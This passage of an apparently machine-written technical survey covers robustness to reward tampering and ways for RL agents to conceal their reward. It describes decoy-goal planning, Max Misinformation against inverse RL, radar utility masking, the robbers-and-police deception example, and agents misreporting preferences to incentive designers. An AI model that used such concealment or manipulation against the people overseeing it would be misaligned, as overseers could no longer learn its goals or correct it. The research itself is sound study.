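| Agent | Adversary trained against this agent | Random tampering | No tampering |
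|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| DPT without this training | 59.4 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 19.1 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did by far the best against trained adversaries, including ones trained against other agents. But it did worst against random tampering, a much weaker attack. This was apparently because it had learned the patterns of trained adversaries, which random changes do not follow.

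AT-DPT's robustness also did not extend to adaptive adversaries, which take the agent's past behaviour into account. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained it only against non-adaptive adversaries, its regret was 22.8 against non-adaptive adversaries and 88.1 against an adaptive one, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2. Training it against adaptive adversaries instead reduced its regret against them to 37.1, but raised its regret against non-adaptive ones to 38.0. Without tampering, its regret was 21.3, more than twice Thompson sampling's.

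Another test used a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, worth 1 and 2 per step. Against the adversary trained to attack it, AT-DPT earned a reward of 241 per episode. Natural policy gradient, a standard learning algorithm, earned 237 against the same adversary, but it needed 100 episodes of practice on each new task, while AT-DPT adapts within an episode. Without tampering, AT-DPT earned 266 and the original DPT earned 302, so the protection reduced the reward by about 12 per cent.

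### Planning with a model of the adversary

An agent can also learn about its adversary while it acts. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, extend value iteration to "threatened" MDPs, in which the next state and the reward depend on the adversary's action b as well as the agent's action a. The agent keeps a belief about how likely each b is in each state, and plans with

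V(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + γ × Σ belief(b′ | s′) × V(s′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over the adversary's possible next actions b′. This is the Bellman equation with the adversary's next move averaged according to the belief. When the agent acts, it does not yet know b, so it picks the action with the best average over b.

The agent forms its belief by counting the adversary's actions. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible action and adds 1 each time it sees the adversary take that action. If there are two actions and it has seen one three times and the other once, it believes their probabilities are 4/6 and 2/6.

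Ružejnikov and Guy tested the method in a game on a 7 × 7 grid, where two players race to collect two coins. A player wins by collecting both, and the game is a draw if each collects one. Moves go in the chosen direction 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the results, averaged over 1,000 runs, against an opponent that always heads for the nearest coin.

| What the agent knew at the start | Wins | Losses | Draws |
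|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions and the opponent's policy | 18.5% | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| Transitions only | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |

The agent almost completely made up for not knowing the opponent's policy, but had much more trouble when it also had to learn the transitions. It did better against opponents that were still learning. Against an ordinary Q-learner, it won 40.6 per cent of games and lost 1.4 per cent when it knew the transitions, and won 26.9 per cent and lost 4.1 per cent when it didn't.

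The opponent in these tests is a rival player, not someone who falsifies rewards, and the agent sees the opponent's action after every step. If the agent could likewise see each change an adversary made to its rewards, it could undo them. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that real adversaries often hide their actions, and leave that case to future work.

An adversary can also exploit the way the agent counts. If the adversary takes one action 1,000 times in some state and then switches to another for the next 100 visits, the agent estimates the new action's probability at only about 9 per cent. Ružejnikov and Guy suggest giving old observations less weight, which would help the agent notice a switch but make its estimates less precise when the adversary's behaviour is stable.

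## Hiding the agent's reward from the adversary

An adversary that can read the agent's reward function can calculate exactly how large a penalty it needs. Otherwise, it has to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, and the agent can make this harder by behaving differently.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses planning by taking an environment and an agent's policy and looking for a reward function that makes the policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives harmless uses, such as a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse, but an adversary can run the same algorithms on its victim.

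Many reward functions are consistent with the same policy. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The agent may also never have faced a choice that would distinguish two candidate rewards.

Only some of this ambiguity protects the agent. The penalty formula depends only on gaps between action values, and adding a potential does not change those gaps, so an adversary can be wrong about the potential and still calculate the right penalty. The size of the gaps matters much more, and an exact planner's behaviour does not reveal it. In the two-route example, the agent takes the long route whether that route is worth 1.8 or 180.

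An agent that randomizes reveals more about its reward. If it chooses among three endings with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities proportional to e^(2 × reward), it picks them 1.6, 11.7 and 86.7 per cent of the time. Each ending is about 7.4 times as likely as the next worst, so an observer can tell that the rewards are evenly spaced. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, the behaviour of such an agent determines its reward except for a potential and for events that never occur under its policy. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can remove the potential too and determine the reward up to a constant.

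### Keeping decoy goals plausible

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, assume that the observer has a short list of possible rewards, such as three places a driver might be heading for. Their "ambiguity" agent computes the action values for every reward on the list in advance, then chooses each action as follows:

1. For each candidate reward, it adds up how much value its actions so far would have wasted. It assumes that the observer gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^(−waste).
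2. It considers only actions that make progress under its true reward.
3. It drops any decoy that it would now have to move away from.
4. It takes the action that leaves the observer most uncertain about the remaining candidates, as measured by entropy.

Suppose the driver's path so far has wasted 1 unit if the destination is A, 1 if it is B and 3 if it is C. The observer then assigns the three destinations probabilities of 47, 47 and 6 per cent. The driver keeps the probabilities of A and B equal for as long as possible.

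Liu and colleagues also tested an "irrationality" agent, which gives some weight to actions that make little sense for any candidate. The tests used 40 route-planning maps with three or five destinations, and a set of Pacman mazes. The deception score is the probability of the most likely decoy minus the probability of the true goal, averaged along the path. A negative score means the true goal usually looked most likely.

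| Agent | Deception score | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | Shortest |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | Shorter than for either irrational agent |
| Mild irrationality | −0.13 | Longer |
| Strong irrationality | −0.01 | In some cases over four times the honest path |

The ambiguity agent was more efficient but only modestly deceptive. Even strong irrationality made a decoy look only about as likely as the true goal. The observer in these tests was an algorithm that did not suspect deception.

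Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to chance. With three destinations, after three-quarters of the path, they guessed the ambiguity agent's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise. The deception worked better with five destinations.

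In all the computer tests, the true goal became easier to identify as the agent travelled. This kind of concealment therefore mostly delays identification. It can defeat an adversary that has to act before the agent arrives, but not one that watches one journey to interfere with later ones.

### Misleading a reward-recovery algorithm

In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) consider an observer that repeatedly watches an agent and runs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on its behavior. One of their examples is forest rangers whose patrols might show poachers where the animals are.

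An earlier method chooses the most random policy that still earns a required minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that this gives the reward very little protection. The resulting policy maximizes the sum of its entropy and a multiple of the reward, which is exactly the behaviour a standard IRL algorithm assumes. An observer that knows how often the agent takes each action in each state can therefore recover the agent's ranking of all policies, however low the minimum is, unless the agent acts completely at random.

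Their alternative, Max Misinformation, gives the agent an "anti-reward" that is high for behaviour the optimal policy avoids. The agent maximizes the anti-reward, subject to earning at least the minimum under its true reward. In one version, the anti-reward for an action is −log of the probability that a nearly optimal policy would take it. This gives about 4.1 for the worst ending, 2.1 for the middle one and 0.1 for the best. If the minimum is 2.5, the agent can take the worst ending a quarter of the time and the best one otherwise. The observer never sees the middle ending and concludes that the agent prefers the worst to the middle. The rule does not always find the most misleading plan, because splitting evenly between the middle and best endings has the same anti-reward but reveals more about the true reward.

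The tests included random MDPs and Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery ice and holes. The observer knew exactly how often the agent took each action in each state. The table compares the recovered reward with the true one. The EPIC distance is zero when two rewards are equivalent for choosing policies.

| Environment | Correlation, random policy | Correlation, Max Misinformation | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, Max Misinformation |
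|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The agent chooses how much reward to give up by setting a minimum reward, and the observer's estimate improves as that minimum rises. Max Misinformation had only a small advantage over a method that adds noise during learning. The correlations in three environments were 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 with noise and 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 with the version of Max Misinformation described above. Another version did worse than noise in all three. The main benefit of Max Misinformation is that it guarantees the minimum reward, whereas adding noise made the agent's reward vary widely.

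Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers that expected deception. Both grouped the states the agent visited into clusters, then one ran IRL on a random cluster and the other on the most visited cluster. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. This is weak evidence that the method can withstand an informed opponent, because the researchers found no earlier observers of this kind and had to invent their own. They did not test an observer that searches for rewards under which Max Misinformation would have produced the observed behaviour.

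### Masking a utility function

A third approach exploits the test the observer uses. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars*, study a radar that adjusts its measurements to a target's manoeuvres. The target is the adversary, and it varies its manoeuvres to find out what the radar is maximizing so that it can jam the radar more effectively.

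The radar is like a shopper with a fixed budget. Each manoeuvre sets "prices" for precision in different dimensions, and the radar chooses the combination with the highest utility within its budget. If combination B was also within budget when the radar chose A, then A must be worth at least as much to it as B. Afriat's theorem, from economics, turns such comparisons into linear inequalities that have a solution if and only if some utility function explains all the choices. The solutions give the adversary a set of candidate utility functions.

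The radar's true utility function is in this set, usually well inside it. In "inverse-inverse reinforcement learning", the radar makes the smallest changes to its responses that move its true utility function close to the edge of the set, where it looks like a poor explanation. When the adversary's observations are noisy, the adversary uses a statistical test instead, and the radar minimizes

utility lost − λ × probability that the test rejects its true utility function.

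Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 20 manoeuvres in three dimensions. The table shows the results for a test with a 5 per cent significance level.

| λ | Probability of rejection | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.050 |

The radar's best possible utility is about 1.2 per response, so a loss of 0.05 is at most about 4 per cent. At the 20 per cent significance level, the highest λ made rejection certain but reduced utility by 0.4, which could be as much as a third.

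The conditions favoured the radar because the noise in the adversary's observations had a standard deviation of about 0.45, more than twice the average size of the quantities the adversary was measuring. The rejection rate does not measure how wrong the adversary's best estimate would be. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), by the same three authors, assumes that the adversary does not know about the masking. It extends the method to other IRL algorithms, but the radar has to know which one the adversary uses.

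The same approach can hide other information. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry consider an adversary that already controls the utility function and wants to learn the radar's budget. The radar hides its budget by deliberately exceeding it slightly.

### When the observer's beliefs are unknown

All these methods rely on assumptions about how the observer reasons. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) makes the agent's reward depend on the observer's belief as well as on the agent's state and action. If the next belief depends only on the current belief, state and action, the problem is an ordinary MDP in which each state combines the agent's state with the observer's belief.

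In the main example, robbers move around a grid with three banks, only one of which is their real target. At the target, they gain 10 per step while the police suspect another bank and lose 10 per step while the police suspect the right one. At each step, the police reconsider with probability 0.1 and switch to a bank that the robbers have just approached or reached. Robbers who go straight to the target and stay there average −10 per step in the long run. The best deceptive policy averages about 3.9. Under this policy, the robbers stay at the target until the police suspect it, approach another bank until the police suspect that one, and then return.

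Ornik and Topcu then removed some of the robbers' knowledge:

- **Current belief.** If the robbers cannot see which bank the police suspect, they can keep a probability for each one and update it using the rule by which the police learn. An approximate version of this policy earned less than the policies for the other two cases below, but still far more than going straight to the target.
- **Speed of learning.** Robbers who knew only that the police reconsidered with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 planned for the worst case and averaged about 3.5.
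- **Size of the reward.** Robbers who knew only that success would pay between 1 and 20 also averaged about 3.5.

Not knowing the police's current belief hurt the robbers most, because they needed it to decide when to leave. They could often have worked it out, since a loss of 10 shows that the police suspect the right bank, but the simulated robbers ignored this clue. The police were also easy to fool because they had no memory, so the same trick worked every time.

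### Misleading someone who is learning what to offer

The binary search for an agent's preference gap worked because the agent answered honestly. With a gap of 5.3, an honest agent is eventually offered 5.5 in every round, which leaves it 0.2 better off than refusing would. If the agent lies once by refusing the offer of 6, it loses 0.7 in that round, but the search then ends at 6.25 and the agent gains 0.95 in every later round.

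*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) examines how well any designer of incentives can learn from an agent that may mislead it. The agent's private type is a single number. In each round, the designer sets an incentive using its current estimate of the type, the agent acts, and the designer observes the action with random noise. If the agent deviates from its best response by an amount m, it lowers its payoff in that round by a multiple of m² but shifts the designer's later estimates. The agent has a reason to do this because it wants the designer to hold a false estimate, which in one example is three times the true type.

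The designer estimates the agent's type by subtracting the effect of its own incentives from each observation, averaging all the results so far and rescaling the average. A single deviation by the agent therefore affects the estimate less and less over time, so the agent has to keep deviating to keep the estimate wrong. If it deviates by m in every round, both the designer's loss from the wrong estimate and the agent's total squared deviation grow in proportion to m²T over T rounds.

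Güçlü and colleagues cap the expected value of that total, with a constant weight, at a budget C. They prove that the designer's worst-case regret is of order

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

The designer's average loss per round approaches zero if the agent's budget C grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. For example, a budget of √T leads to a total loss of order √T. The designer does not need to know the budget to achieve this rate. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the agent can make the same deviation in every round, and the average loss does not shrink.

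No other way of estimating the type can achieve a better rate against such an agent, because an agent of one type can imitate another and show the designer exactly the data that the other type would have produced. An agent gains more by imitation when the designer learns more accurately from honest behaviour.

Manipulation can help the designer when its learning rule is poor. In one example, a rule that uses only the latest observation estimates the type at 46 per cent of its true value on average. The agent wants a higher estimate, so its first small deviations bring the estimate closer to the true value. The designer's average loss fell from 0.1461 to 0.1457 with a tiny manipulation budget, then rose to 0.155 with a larger one.

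These results cover a one-dimensional type, quadratic costs and a fixed form of incentive. A planner's reward in an MDP has many dimensions, so an agent can misreport it in more ways and the designer has more to check.

### When concealment is worth its cost

Concealment usually lowers the agent's reward on every run, whether or not anyone attacks. It may also achieve nothing, because an adversary can choose a penalty that works for every plausible reward, as U2 does. In the two-route example, an adversary that was unsure of the rewards needed a larger penalty, but the agent still took the short route and earned 1. Hiding the reward therefore doesn't help the agent against an adversary that can impose any penalty without losing anything itself.

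The objection is weaker when large changes are impossible or expensive. If the size of each change is limited, the adversary may be unable to set a penalty large enough for every plausible reward. An adversary that pays bonuses has to pay more when it is unsure how much the agent needs, and the agent keeps the difference. Hiding the reward also helps the agent when the adversary needs to know which goal the agent values, not just how much. In Ornik and Topcu's example, the police can guard only one bank at a time, so a larger penalty at the wrong bank does not help them.

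Even then, concealment helps only if a successful attack is fairly likely. Suppose the agent in the two-route example hides its preferences by taking the short route one day in ten, which lowers its average reward from 1.8 to 1.72. After a successful attack, its reward is 1 with or without concealment. If attacks would succeed 10 per cent of the time without concealment, preventing all of them would only make up for the lost reward. If they would succeed half the time, concealment helps only if it reduces their success rate to below about 44 per cent.
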